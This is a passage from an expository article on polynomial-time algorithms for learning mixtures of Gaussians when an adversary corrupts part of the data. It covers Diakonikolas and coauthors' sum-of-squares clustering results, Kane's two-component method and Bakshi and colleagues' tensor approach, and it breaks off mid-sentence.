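# Ilias Diakonikolas and coauthors on robustly learning mixtures of Gaussians

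## The problem: learning a Gaussian mixture from corrupted data

A Gaussian mixture is a probability distribution for data that come from several groups, each with its own Gaussian (normal) distribution. Each data point is generated by picking a group at random, with fixed probabilities, and then drawing the point from that group's distribution. Karl Pearson used the idea in 1894 to analyze measurements of crabs. The ratio of forehead length to body width in his data did not follow a single Gaussian, according to *Clustering and Sum of Squares Proofs, Part 1*, a tutorial by the computer scientist Samuel Hopkins on Windows on Theory. Pearson concluded that the crabs belonged to two species and estimated the mean of each by matching moments, which are averages of powers of the data. Basic machine learning packages now include routines for fitting such mixtures.

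Fitting a Gaussian mixture becomes much harder when some of the data are wrong. Ilias Diakonikolas, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and several sets of coauthors showed that it can still be done in polynomial time even if an adversary controls a small constant share of the data. *Robustly Learning any Clusterable Mixture of Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2020) solved the case where the groups barely overlap. *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians* (Bakshi, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021; presented at STOC 2022) removed that condition.

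### Mixtures, distances and goals

In d dimensions, a Gaussian N(μ, Σ) has a mean vector μ, which is its centre, and a covariance matrix Σ, which fixes its width in every direction. A mixture of k Gaussians is the distribution

F = w₁N(μ₁, Σ₁) + … + wₖN(μₖ, Σₖ).

The k Gaussians are the components. The weights w₁, …, wₖ are the probabilities of the groups, so they are nonnegative and sum to 1. Of F's parameters, the learner is given only k. A covariance matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries, so a mixture of three components in 100 dimensions has 15,452 unknown numbers. Both papers hold k fixed and let d grow.

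Both papers measure how far apart two distributions P and Q are by total variation distance, the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Two bell curves of variance 1 with centres one standard deviation apart have distance about 0.38; at four standard deviations it is about 0.95. Changing the units of the data does not change this distance. An error of one centimetre in a component's mean produces a large distance if the component is a centimetre wide and a tiny one if it is a kilometre wide.

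"Learning" a mixture can mean several things. Clustering means sorting the data points by the component that produced them. Parameter recovery means closely estimating each true component and its weight, in any order. Proper learning requires only finding a Gaussian mixture whose overall distribution is close to F.

A learner can achieve one of these goals without achieving the others, as Moitra and Valiant (2010) explain in *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*. If two components coincide, no amount of data will reveal their separate weights or which of them produced a given point, yet a learner can merge them without worsening the overall fit. It can likewise miss a component of negligible weight without harming the fit. So proper learning makes sense for every mixture, while clustering and parameter recovery require conditions on the mixture. A good overall fit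 also does not guarantee accurate components. Moitra and Valiant construct two mixtures whose weights and pairwise component distances are all at least 1/k. As whole distributions, the two differ by an amount of order e^(−k/30), but their components do not match even to within 1/4.

### What the adversary may do

Robust statistics models bad data with an adversary who can corrupt a fraction ε of the data, called the outlier fraction. In the mildest version, which goes back to Peter Huber in 1964, the adversary can only add outliers. The data come from (1−ε)X + εN, where X is the true distribution and N is any noise distribution the adversary chooses.

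In the total variation model, the adversary may choose any distribution F within total variation distance ε of X, and the algorithm receives independent samples from F. The adversary can now remove probability as well as add it, for instance by moving some from the left tail of a bell curve to the right.

Under strong contamination, the adversary looks at the n clean data points, replaces any εn of them with points of its choice, and shuffles the result. It has unlimited computing power. The remaining clean points can be a biased sample, because the adversary chose which ones to remove.

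Diakonikolas and colleagues work with strong contamination in their 2020 paper. Bakshi and colleagues state their theorem for the total variation model, but remark that the algorithm also withstands strong contamination if it gets two independent corrupted samples from the same mixture.

### Why the error should not grow with the dimension

When an ε fraction of the data are outliers, the unavoidable error in estimating the mean of a single Gaussian is of order ε standard deviations. Lai, Rao and Vempala point out in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (2016) that this holds in every dimension. It is hard to get close to this error with an algorithm that runs in reasonable time.

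*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) reviews the obvious methods, which are either inaccurate in high dimensions or too slow. A single distant point can move the ordinary average arbitrarily far. Estimating each coordinate separately leaves an error of about ε in every one, which adds up to ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, also errs by about ε√d in the worst case. Another generalization of the median, due to John Tukey, achieves the right error, but the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in d.

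An example with d = 10,000, ε = 1% and a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction shows where the √d comes from. A clean point typically lies about √d = 100 from the centre, since each of the 10,000 coordinates contributes about 1 to the squared distance. If the adversary places its 1% of points at distance 100 too, all in the same direction, their distance from the centre doesn't distinguish them from clean points. But they shift the average by 0.01 × 100 = 1 standard deviation, which gives a total variation error of 0.38. In a million dimensions, the same attack shifts the average by 10 standard deviations, and the estimated Gaussian hardly overlaps the true one.

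An error guarantee of ε√d is useful only when ε is well below 1/√d, so recording more measurements per data point would make the method tolerate a smaller fraction of bad points. Both papers therefore require an error bound that may depend on ε and k but not on d.

### Why the algorithms of 2010 fail

A decade earlier, Moitra and Valiant, and independently Belkin and Sinha (2010) in *Polynomial Learning of Distribution Families*, solved the problem for data without outliers. Their algorithms learn any mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, even if the components overlap heavily, in time polynomial in d and in the inverse of the desired accuracy.

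Moitra and Valiant reduce the problem to one dimension. Their algorithm first rescales the data so that the whole mixture has variance about 1 in every direction. It then picks a random direction and about d² further directions close to it, and projects the data onto each. Each projection is a one-dimensional mixture, which the algorithm fits by computing the first 4k−2 moments of the projected data and searching a grid of candidate parameters for the set whose moments match best. This works because nearly equal moments provably imply nearly equal parameters. Because the directions are close together, the fitted components change little from one to the next, so the algorithm can match them across directions. Each projected mean or variance gives one linear equation for the unknown μ or Σ, and d² directions are enough to solve for both. With three or more components, two may merge in projection.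 When this happens, the algorithm splits the data along a direction in which some recovered component has very small variance, and starts again on the parts.

Belkin and Sinha project onto spaces of dimension 2k²+2 instead of onto lines, and use real algebraic geometry to show that finitely many moments determine the mixture.

Moments are averages of powers, so one sufficiently distant outlier ruins them. Discarding distant points would fix this, but not the loss of signal in projection, which Bakshi and colleagues identify as the real obstacle. If every pair of components has total variation distance at least δ, a random one-dimensional projection is only guaranteed to keep some pair about δ/√d apart. For d = 10,000, that is about δ/100, or 0.005 for components at distance 0.5. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can move the projected distribution by 0.01, twice that gap, and so can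 make one component look like the other. Even at δ = 1, the largest possible value, the gap is about 0.01, no more than the adversary can move the distribution.

Recombining the projections makes the problem worse. The lemma that Moitra and Valiant use for this step bounds the error of the recombined mean by √d · ε₁/ε₂, where ε₁ is the error in each projection and ε₂, much smaller than 1, is the spacing between directions. With 1% of outliers, no method can push ε₁ much below 0.01, so at d = 10,000 the bound exceeds one standard deviation. Bakshi and colleagues consider whether outliers might be harmless when projected onto a random direction, but they see no way to use this, partly because the algorithm needs carefully chosen directions.

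### What was known by early 2020

The first efficient methods with low error in high dimensions came in 2016, for a single Gaussian. The filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues introduced that year uses a side effect of the attack described above. The outliers at distance 100 shift the average by only 1, but they raise the variance along their common direction from 1 to about 100. The filter finds the direction of largest variance and, if that variance is suspiciously high, removes points that lie far out along it, then repeats. Once no direction has suspiciously high variance, the remaining outliers cannot shift the average much. A more elaborate version for unknown covariances learns an arbitrary Gaussian to total variation error of order ε·log^(3/2)(1/ε), from roughly d²/ε² samples. The concurrent algorithms of Lai and colleagues cover more general distributions, but their error still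 grows with the dimension, though only as √(log d).

This kind of filter does not carry over directly to mixtures, because variance can also be high in a direction along which two genuine components are far apart. The 2016 paper did give an algorithm for mixtures of spherical Gaussians, whose covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix. The algorithm learns the mixture's overall distribution to an error of about √ε times a polynomial in k.

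Efficient algorithms for locating individual spherical components of variance 1 long required the means to be at least k^(1/4) apart. Three teams independently improved on this in 2017 and 2018. Hopkins and Li (2017), in *Mixture Models, Robustness, and Sum of Squares Proofs*, lowered the required separation to k^γ for any fixed γ > 0. Kothari and Steinhardt (2017), in *Better Agnostic Clustering via Relaxed Tensor Norms*, and Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart reached similar results. All three algorithms also tolerate some corruption.

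The problem remained unsolved for Gaussians with general covariances. In their 2020 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that this earlier work defines a good cluster using only upper bounds on its moments, and that this definition fails even for two elongated Gaussians on opposite sides of a plane. In 2019, He Jia and Santosh Vempala had handled some pairs of separated Gaussians, but not pairs whose variances differ sharply along one direction. Later in 2020, Kane solved the case of two arbitrary components with equal weights. The same case with arbitrary weights remained open until the work of Bakshi and colleagues.

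### From proofs to algorithms: the sum-of-squares method

The 2017 papers by Hopkins and Li and by Kothari and Steinhardt, and both papers on general mixtures, rely on the sum-of-squares method, which turns a certain kind of proof into an algorithm. The method starts from an identifiability proof, a proof that any answer passing a list of checks must be close to the truth.

Windows on Theory gives a one-dimensional example. The data consist of k clusters of equal size, each with variance 1, and their means are at least Δ apart. A set S of points passes the check if it is the size of a cluster and its t-th moment about its own mean is at most 2t^(t/2), about what a Gaussian would give. If two sets that pass share a fraction α of their points, their means differ by at most 4√t/α^(1/t). Suppose S passes and takes a quarter of its points from one true cluster and a quarter from another. With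 t = 4, the mean of S is within 11.4 of both true means, so those means are at most 22.8 apart. This is impossible if the true means are 30 apart, so S must draw nearly all its points from one cluster. The check therefore identifies the clusters approximately, but searching for S directly would require trying about 2ⁿ subsets of the n data points.

The way around the search is to restrict the proof. A sum-of-squares proof of a polynomial inequality writes the difference of its two sides using squares of polynomials and the given constraints. Take a variable w with the constraint w² = w, which forces w to be 0 or 1. To prove that w ≤ 1, write

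1 − w = (1 − w)² + (w − w²).

The first term on the right is a square and the constraint makes the second term zero, so the left side cannot be negative. The degree of a proof is the highest degree of any term in it, which is 2 here.

An average over all solutions of the constraints would assign a number to every polynomial in the variables. A pseudo-expectation Ẽ of degree D is a computable object that imitates such an average for polynomials of degree at most D. It is linear, gives the constant 1 the value 1, gives every square a nonnegative value, and respects the constraints, even after they are multiplied by squares. It need not come from an actual collection of solutions. The survey *Semialgebraic Proofs and Efficient Algorithm Design* calls such objects generalized expectation functions. Applying Ẽ to both sides of the identity above gives 1 − Ẽ[w] = Ẽ[(1 − w)²] + 0 ≥ 0, so Ẽ[w] ≤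 1. The same argument works for any sum-of-squares proof of degree at most D, so a pseudo-expectation satisfies every inequality that has such a proof.

Finding a pseudo-expectation means solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex program that can be solved efficiently (Schramm 2022, *Implementing sum-of-squares algorithms with semidefinite programming*). The unknowns are the values of Ẽ on all products of at most D variables. With n variables there are about n^D unknowns, and the running time is n^O(D). This is polynomial for constant D, but rarely practical. With 1,000 variables and D = 4, there are about 42 billion unknowns.

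For clustering, each data point i gets a variable wᵢ, equal to 1 if the point belongs to the candidate cluster S and 0 otherwise. The checks on S become polynomial constraints on these variables. The number of points that S shares with a true cluster is a sum of wᵢ's, so the product of its overlaps with two different true clusters is a sum of terms wᵢwⱼ, a polynomial of degree 2. Identifiability means that this product is small. If this has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof, then the product is also small under Ẽ, even though the algorithm never finds an actual S and does not know the true clusters. In the table of numbers Ẽ[wᵢwⱼ], the entries for pairs from different clusters therefore have a small sum, and a final rounding step uses the table to group the points.

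The tutorial's proof needs little beyond Hölder's inequality and the triangle inequality, which both have low-degree sum-of-squares versions. It also assumes that every cluster has variance 1. For components with arbitrary covariances, the main task is to find checks that a mixed-up cluster fails and a low-degree proof that it fails them.

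## Separated components: clustering through a sum-of-squares proof

In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues found such checks for mixtures whose components barely overlap. Their theorem assumes that every weight is at least w_min, and it uses two positive numbers, a large F and a small f, that depend only on w_min. The algorithm succeeds with high probability if every pair of components has total variation distance at least 1 − f and the outlier fraction ε is at most f. It needs n = d^F/poly(ε) corrupted points and time n^F, and it returns k Gaussians and k weights. Each returned Gaussian is within total variation distance Õ(ε) of a different true component, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors and the proof gives ε·log(1/ε). The errors in the weights add up to O(ε).

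If all weights are equal, w_min is 1/k, so for a fixed k, F is a constant and the running time is polynomial in d. The components may have any covariances and may even share a mean.

Clustering is impossible without some separation. If two equally likely components have distance 0.9, even someone who knows both exactly will misplace 5% of the points. The paper is less clear about how small the overlap (1 minus the distance) must be. The bound f in the theorem does not depend on ε, but the abstract requires the overlap to be below a power of ε. The last step of the proof uses the abstract's condition, so that is the safer reading.

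### Three ways for Gaussians to be nearly disjoint

The proof first turns small overlap into a statement about means and covariances. Suppose that two Gaussians P and Q overlap by at most δ, and write L = log(1/δ). Then at least one of these holds:

- **Means:** in some direction, the means differ by at least L^(1/6)/10 times the square root of the summed variances.
- **Variances:** in some direction, one variance is at least L^(1/6) times the other.
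- **Covariances:** the squared relative Frobenius distance between the covariance matrices is at least of order L/log L.

Rescaling space so that P has covariance I turns Q's covariance into a matrix S. The relative Frobenius distance between P and Q is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of I − S. If the rescaled Q has variances λ₁, …, λ_d along its principal axes, this distance equals √(Σᵢ(1 − λᵢ)²).

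The proof of the lemma uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of overlap, which has an explicit formula for Gaussians. By this formula, if no direction separates the means, the λᵢ must deviate from 1 by a large total amount. Either a single λᵢ is extreme, which gives a direction with very different variances, or many moderate deviations add up to a large Frobenius distance. The lemma's bounds grow slowly, and it guarantees a variance ratio of 10 only when L reaches a million, which corresponds to an overlap of e^(−1,000,000).

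The covariance case has no counterpart in low dimensions. For example, when d = 10,000, two Gaussians with mean 0 and covariances I and 1.1·I have standard deviations of 1 and about 1.05 along any line, where their total variation distance is only about 0.02. But a point's squared length sums the squares of all 10,000 coordinates, so the small differences add up. The squared length is about 10,000 ± 141 (one standard deviation) for the first Gaussian and 11,000 ± 156 for the second, so a cutoff near 10,475 misclassifies only about 0.04% of the points. The relative Frobenius distance is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.

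### Why a candidate cluster cannot mix two components

We first assume that there are no outliers and that the k clusters have equal size. A candidate cluster S is a set of n/k of the n points. We check S by shifting and rescaling it to mean 0 and covariance I, then requiring all its moments up to some order t to nearly match those of a standard Gaussian. The tolerance shrinks as an inverse power of the dimension d, which is one reason the algorithm needs so many points.

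Let α₁ and α₂ be the shares of S that come from two different true clusters. The identifiability proof shows that α₁ and α₂ cannot both be large. It uses a polynomial p, which Diakonikolas and colleagues call a witnessing polynomial, and bounds the variance of p over S from below and above. If both shares are large, the bounds contradict each other.

When a direction v separates the means or the variances, p(x) is the coordinate of x along v. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the first cluster along v, and σ_S that of S. If the means are a distance Δ apart, pairs of points from different clusters contribute roughly α₁α₂Δ² to the variance of S. If the second cluster is much wider than the first, its points in S cannot all be close together, so they also make σ_S large.

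The upper bound comes from anti-concentration, which means that a distribution puts little probability in any narrow band. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ puts at most about 0.8·a/σ of its probability within a of its centre. Most of S's points from the first cluster lie in a band a few σ₁ wide. If S behaves like a Gaussian, that band can hold a share α₁ only if σ_S is at most of order σ₁/α₁. For separated means, the two bounds together give α₁³α₂ ≤ O(σ₁²/Δ²), which is tiny when Δ is much larger than σ₁.

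For separated variances, suppose a candidate cluster is split equally between two Gaussians with mean 0 and variances 1 and 1,000,000. Its overall variance is about 500,000, so its standard deviation is about 707. Nearly all of the narrow half lies within ±2, so that range contains about 48% of the candidate's points. A single Gaussian with standard deviation 707 would have only 0.2% of its points there.

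The algorithm checks moments instead of counting points in bands, but a polynomial links the two. For any τ between 0 and 1, there is a polynomial q, of degree about 1/τ² up to logarithmic factors, that is never negative, is at least 1 − τ on the interval from −τ to τ, and has average O(τ) under a standard Gaussian. The average of q over the rescaled candidate depends only on the candidate's moments, which match the Gaussian ones, so it is also O(τ). Therefore, only an O(τ) share of the points can lie within ±τ. Since the argument uses only polynomial inequalities, it has a sum-of-squares version, known as certifiable anti-concentration.

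If two clusters are separated only in relative Frobenius distance, the polynomial p has to be quadratic. For the covariances I and 1.1·I in 10,000 dimensions, p is a multiple of the squared length. A candidate drawn equally from the two clusters has squared lengths around 10,000 and 11,000, with an overall standard deviation of about 522. A Gaussian with the same covariance, 1.05·I, would have a standard deviation of about 148. For any mixing proportions α₁ and α₂, the gap of 1,000 between the two groups adds α₁α₂ × 1,000,000 to the variance, while a Gaussian with the candidate's covariance would have a variance of at most 24,200. To stay within that limit, a candidate drawn from just these two clusters must take at least about 97.5% of its points from one of them.

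### Why upper bounds on moments are not enough

For spherical components of variance 1, it was enough to require that the candidate's moments not be too large, because every candidate could be compared with the same fixed scale. When the covariances are unknown, the only available scale is the candidate's own, and mixing two clusters inflates it. For example, the even moments of the candidate with variances 1 and 1,000,000 are all smaller than those of its wide half, a Gaussian with only about twice the candidate's variance. An upper bound loose enough to allow a factor of two in the variance therefore accepts this candidate.

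Tightening the bound on one moment does not help either. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider a mixture of two narrow Gaussians very far apart on a line, with weights of about 0.211 and 0.789. The mixture's fourth moment is three times its squared variance, as for a single Gaussian. Its third moment differs, giving a skewness of about 1.41 instead of a Gaussian's 0. The researchers present this example as strong evidence, but not proof, that the check also needs lower bounds.

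Bakshi and Kothari (2020), in *Outlier-Robust Clustering of Non-Spherical Mixtures*, give another example, in which two distributions both output 0 with probability η and otherwise draw from bell curves centred at 0 with different variances. Both satisfy Gaussian-like upper bounds on their moments, and they overlap by at least η, yet their variances can be arbitrarily far apart. This violates the identifiability proof's requirement that distributions with large overlap have similar parameters. Anti-concentration excludes such distributions because they put a fixed share of their probability on a single point.

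### Why outliers barely move the checked moments

The algorithm receives only the corrupted points, so its constraints include unknowns that represent the clean points. These unknowns must match the data at all but εn positions and pass the moment checks. A few mismatches could still greatly change the averages in the proof.

Let S and T be two sets of m points that share all but εm of them, let g be any function, and write E_S for the average over S. The shared points contribute equally to both averages of g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remaining ε fraction of S contributes at most √ε·√(E_S[g²]), and the same holds for T. Hence

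|E_S[g] − E_T[g]| ≤ √ε·(√(E_S[g²]) + √(E_T[g²])).

The proof applies this to g = p², where p is a low-degree polynomial, which requires bounding the average of p⁴ in terms of the average of p². For Gaussians, the average of p⁴ is at most a constant times the square of the average of p², where the constant depends only on the degree of p. This property, called hypercontractivity, has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof ("certifiable" hypercontractivity), and sets with Gaussian-like moments inherit it. The averages of p² over S and T therefore agree up to a factor of 1 ± O(√ε).

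For a coordinate with mean 0, the constant is 3. With ε = 1%, the variances of S and T along any direction then differ by a factor of at most about 1.42, whatever the dimension. The earlier attack, with 1% of the points at distance 100 in one direction, fails the check because it makes the fourth moment in that direction about 100 times the squared variance, instead of 3 times.

### A missing variance bound

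The first version of the 2020 paper claimed a running time of (d/ε)^poly(k). Diakonikolas and colleagues found a gap in that analysis after seeing a draft by Bakshi and Kothari, who were working independently on the same problem.

The gap lay in the translation into sum-of-squares form. Anti-concentration loses a small additive term τ, so the upper bound on the candidate's variance has the form

(α₁ − τ)·σ_S² ≤ C·σ₁²,

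where C depends on τ. To combine it with the lower bound, the proof multiplies an inequality by α₁ − τ. This is valid only if α₁ exceeds τ. An ordinary proof can treat the other case separately, because then α₁ is small and there is nothing left to show. A low-degree sum-of-squares proof has no evident way to split into cases like this.

The repaired proof moves the τ term to the other side:

α₁·σ_S² ≤ C·σ₁² + τ·σ_S².

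Now the multiplier α₁ is never negative, but the right-hand side contains the candidate's own variance σ_S². If a third component has very large variance in this direction, τ·σ_S² can exceed the gap between the two clusters. The proof therefore needs a bound on σ_S² in advance.

Diakonikolas and colleagues obtain one by considering the whole mixture instead of a single pair. They show that at least one of three situations holds. In the first, some direction splits the components into two groups whose means are far apart compared with the components' widths, and this separation is comparable to the spread of the whole mixture. In the second, some direction splits them into a high-variance and a low-variance group, and the high variances are comparable to the mixture's. In the third, all covariances are comparable, and every pair differs in relative Frobenius distance. In the first two, the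 variance of any candidate is at most a function of k times that of the mixture, so a small enough τ makes the extra term negligible.

This argument controls only pairs of components in opposite groups, so the algorithm can use it to split the mixture in two but must then start again on each part. The repair also greatly increases the resources the algorithm needs. The only bound that Diakonikolas and colleagues give on F(k) is a tower of exponentials k^(k^(…^k)) whose height is polynomial in k. For scale, a tower of three 3s is about 7.6 trillion. They did not try to optimize this bound.

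### The algorithm

For each data point i, the algorithm has the membership variable wᵢ, the coordinates of the stand-in X′ᵢ, and a variable zᵢ that marks whether X′ᵢ equals the observed point Xᵢ. Polynomial constraints force wᵢ and zᵢ to be 0 or 1, fix the size of the candidate and the number of changed points, and impose the moment checks. The rescaling uses the square root of the candidate's covariance and its inverse, so extra matrix variables represent them.

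1. **Forming pieces.** The algorithm computes a pseudo-expectation Ẽ that satisfies the constraints and puts as much weight as possible on points not yet covered. It draws a point i with probability proportional to Ẽ[wᵢ], then includes each point j in a piece with probability Ẽ[wᵢwⱼ]/Ẽ[wᵢ]. This ratio imitates the probability that j belongs to the candidate cluster, given that i does. About k·log(1/η) rounds cover all but an η fraction of the data, on average. By the identifiability proof, Ẽ[wᵢwⱼ] is small in total over pairs from opposite groups of components, so each piece lies almost entirely in one group.
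2. **Splitting.** The algorithm does not know which pieces belong together, so it tries every way of dividing them into two groups, and repeats the whole procedure on each group until it reaches single clusters. The result is a list of candidate clusterings. The length of the list does not depend on d or n, and at least one entry is correct except for a small constant fraction of the points.
3. **Re-estimating.** To each cluster in each candidate clustering, the algorithm applies the 2016 method for a single Gaussian, which treats misplaced points as outliers. For the right clustering, this gives Gaussians within distance 1/10 of the true components. The algorithm then takes fresh data and assigns each point to the Gaussian with the highest density there. Because the true components barely overlap, even these rough estimates misplace only an O(ε) fraction of the points. Running the 2016 method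 on the new clusters brings the error down to Õ(ε).
4. **Choosing.** Each candidate clustering has now produced a mixture. A tournament on further data picks one whose distance from the data's distribution is at most three times the best available, plus ε. Two mixtures with well-separated components can be this close only if their components match. A last round of assignment and estimation then gives the error bound for each component.

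### Bakshi and Kothari's algorithm

Bakshi and Kothari also bound the variance of quadratic polynomials from both sides and ran into the same obstacle. Their first version handled it with a parameter κ, the largest ratio between the variances of two components in any direction, and ran in time d raised to a power proportional to log κ. For two components κ is unnecessary, because no third component can inflate the variance. Their final version removes κ for every k, also by splitting the mixture recursively.

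That version has an accuracy parameter η. It runs in time d^poly(k/η), requires an overlap of at most exp(−poly(k/η)^k), and misclassifies at most a k^O(k)·(ε + η) fraction of the points. To make this fraction small, η has to be below k^(−O(k)), which raises the running time to d^(k^O(k)). That running time is far below a tower of exponentials, but the error is worse than the Õ(ε) of Diakonikolas and colleagues. The factor in the detailed theorem is k^(2k), which is 729 for three components, so in that case the guarantee is informative only if ε is below roughly 0.1%.

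Bakshi and Kothari handle only mixtures with equal weights, but the components need not be Gaussian. Their proof uses only certifiable anti-concentration, certifiable hypercontractivity and a bound on the variance of quadratic polynomials, so it also applies to stretched and shifted copies of the uniform distribution on a sphere. The two teams combined their work in a joint FOCS 2020 paper, *Outlier-Robust Clustering of Gaussians and Other Non-Spherical Mixtures*.

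### Unequal weights

The detailed proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues also assumes equal weights, although their theorem does not. In an appendix, they sketch a reduction to the equal-weight case that replaces each component of weight λᵢ with λᵢ/λ₁ identical copies of weight λ₁, where λ₁ is the smallest weight. For example, if the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the second component becomes four copies of weight 0.2.

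Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Settling the Robust Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians*, report that this argument does not work. One apparent problem is that the copies coincide, whereas the proof for equal weights requires every pair of components to be nearly disjoint. Another is that the ratio λᵢ/λ₁ need not be a whole number. Liu and Moitra's own algorithm built on the clustering method, so they at first had to assume that the weights were fractions with bounded denominators. Bakshi, Diakonikolas and their coauthors repaired the argument in the first version of their paper on overlapping components, using essentially the same techniques. Liu and Moitra note that the repair also improved the dependence on the smallest weight from exponential to polynomial.

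## Overlapping components: partial clustering and tensor decomposition

Clustering cannot handle components that overlap heavily. If two equally likely Gaussians have variance 1 and centres one standard deviation apart, even the best rule assigns 31% of the points to the wrong component. Fitting a Gaussian to each cluster would therefore leave an error that does not go to 0 as ε does.

Moments avoid this problem because computing them does not require sorting the points by component. The 2010 algorithms learned overlapping components from moments of low-dimensional projections, where outliers can hide the differences between components. A robust algorithm has to estimate the moments in all d dimensions at once.

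### Two components of equal weight

Kane's *Robust Learning of Mixtures of Gaussians* (2020) gives an algorithm for robustly learning a mixture of two arbitrary Gaussians of equal weight. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, and its error is a fixed power of ε.

The algorithm first guesses whether the two components are nearly disjoint. If they are, the clustering algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues applies. If not, the mixture's second and fourth moments are related closely enough to estimate its covariance robustly, which is not true of arbitrary mixtures. It can then shift and rescale the data so that the mixture has mean 0 and covariance I. This leaves two components of the form N(μ, I − μμᵀ + A) and N(−μ, I − μμᵀ − A), with only the vector μ and the matrix A unknown.

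To find them, Kane uses moment tensors. An order-m tensor is an array of numbers with m indices, so a matrix has order 2. The raw fourth-order moment tensor holds the averages of all products x_a·x_b·x_c·x_d of four coordinates. Robust methods can estimate such an array with total error of order √ε, but only if no combination of its entries with squared coefficients summing to 1 varies much from point to point. Raw moments don't meet this condition. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, |x|⁴/d is such a combination, but its standard deviation grows like √d and is about 283 when d = 10,000.

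Hermite tensors correct for this by subtracting lower-order terms. In one dimension, x⁴ becomes x⁴ − 6x² + 3, which averages 0 for a standard Gaussian. In any dimension, a combination of fourth-order Hermite entries whose squared coefficients sum to 1 has standard deviation at most √24, about 4.9, for a standard Gaussian. For the rescaled mixture, the bound depends on the sizes of μ and A, but not on d.

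Because the weights are equal and the two components mirror each other, most terms in the averages cancel. The sixth-order Hermite tensor averages to 16 times the sixth tensor power of μ, which reveals μ up to its sign. The fourth-order one averages to Sym(3A⊗A − 2μ⊗μ⊗μ⊗μ), where Sym averages an array over all orderings of its indices. Once μ is known, the algorithm can remove its contribution, which leaves an estimate of Sym(A⊗A). The entries of this tensor are

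(1/3)(A_ab·A_cd + A_ac·A_bd + A_ad·A_bc).

Reading A off from these mixed products takes another step. Choose a vector x, multiply each entry by x_c·x_d, and sum over c and d. This collapses the tensor to the matrix

(1/3)[(xᵀAx)A + 2(Ax)(Ax)ᵀ].

The first term is a multiple of A. The second is an error that has rank 1 in any dimension, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. For example, let A be the diagonal matrix diag(1, 1, −1) and x = e₁, the first coordinate vector. Then xᵀAx = 1 and Ax = e₁, so the collapse gives diag(1, 1/3, −1/3). This is A/3 except in the first entry, which is too large by 2/3.

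Kane removes the error by collapsing the tensor twice. In the example, collapsing with e₂ instead of e₁ gives diag(1/3, 1, −1/3). Subtracting the two results cancels A and leaves diag(2/3, −2/3, 0), so the errors lie in the first two coordinates. In general, Kane's algorithm uses two pairs of random vectors and guesses the factors that make A cancel. The difference then has rank at most 4, so the algorithm can search a four-dimensional space for the error. If A is itself close to rank 3, the algorithm needs a separate, similar search.

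Unequal weights break the symmetry that produces the cancellations, and a very small weight makes the clustering step slow. With more than two components, some pairs may be nearly disjoint while others overlap, and the tensor also combines several unknown matrices.

### The theorems for k components

Bakshi and colleagues overcame these difficulties for every fixed k. Their main theorem places no condition on the weights, on the covariances or on the separation between components. A component may even have variance 0 in some directions, apart from limits on numerical precision. Their paper contains three results:

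- **Proper learning:** from d^O(k) samples, up to factors depending on log(1/ε), the algorithm finds a mixture of k Gaussians within total variation distance 1/(log(1/ε))^(C_k) of the true one. It runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for fixed k. The exponent C_k is positive and depends only on k.
- **Smaller error:** a modified algorithm reduces the error to O(ε^(c_k)), where c_k also depends only on k. It needs a number of samples that is polynomial in 1/ε as well.
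- **Parameter recovery:** the components that the algorithm returns are also close to the true ones, after grouping true components that are nearly identical.

Only the first result appeared in the original 2020 version. The other two came later, after the concurrent work of Liu and Moitra.

The third result allows for groups because no algorithm can separate components that are too close together. For example, if three components have weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the first two almost coincide, the algorithm may return two components with weights near 0.6 and 0.4. The theorem guarantees that each returned component is within a fixed power of ε of every true component in its group, and that its weight is equally close to the group's total. The grouping may leave out some true components, but their combined weight is also at most a power of ε. If the true components are all far enough apart,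 each group contains only one.

### Splitting and rescaling

The algorithm is easiest to follow when the smallest weight, w_min, is not tiny. It begins with partial clustering, which splits the data into two parts so that each component's points fall almost entirely in one part. This requires only one pair of separated components. If three components of variance 1 have centres 0, 1 and 1,000 on a line, partial clustering can split off the third and keep the first two together.

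Bakshi and colleagues adapt the sum-of-squares algorithm of Bakshi and Kothari for this purpose. If some pair of components is separated in its means, variances or covariances, there is a large gap when all the components are ordered by the relevant quantity. As in the fully separated case, a candidate cluster cannot take many points from both sides of the gap. The algorithm repeats the split until no part contains a separated pair.

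Next, the algorithm robustly estimates the mean and covariance of each part and normalizes the part to mean 0 and covariance I. The covariance estimate has to be accurate in Frobenius distance, not just along each direction.

After rescaling, the remaining unknowns are bounded independently of d. A component of weight 1/4 has a mean within about 2 of the centre, since otherwise it alone would raise the mixture's variance above 1. Because no two components are separated, each covariance is within a bounded Frobenius distance of I and every variance is bounded away from 0. Under these conditions, good estimates of the means and covariances give a mixture close to the true one in total variation distance.

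### Collapsing the tensor of a mixture

The algorithm now estimates the Hermite tensors of all orders up to 4k, with an error of about √ε times a factor that depends on k and w_min. Suppose for simplicity that all means are 0, and write Sᵢ for the difference between the i-th covariance and I. The fourth-order tensor then averages to

3·Σᵢ wᵢ·Sym(Sᵢ⊗Sᵢ).

This tensor need not determine the Sᵢ. Even without the symmetrization, it would be a weighted sum of the "squares" of the Sᵢ, treated as long vectors, and different sets of vectors can have the same sum of squares. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same sum of matrices vvᵀ after both are rotated by 45 degrees. Standard tensor decomposition methods exclude such cases by assuming that the components are in some sense generic. Bakshi and colleagues make no such assumption and accept a list of candidates that contains good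 ones, an approach they call list-decodable tensor decomposition.

To produce the list, the algorithm collapses the tensor with random pairs of vectors x and y. Each collapse gives

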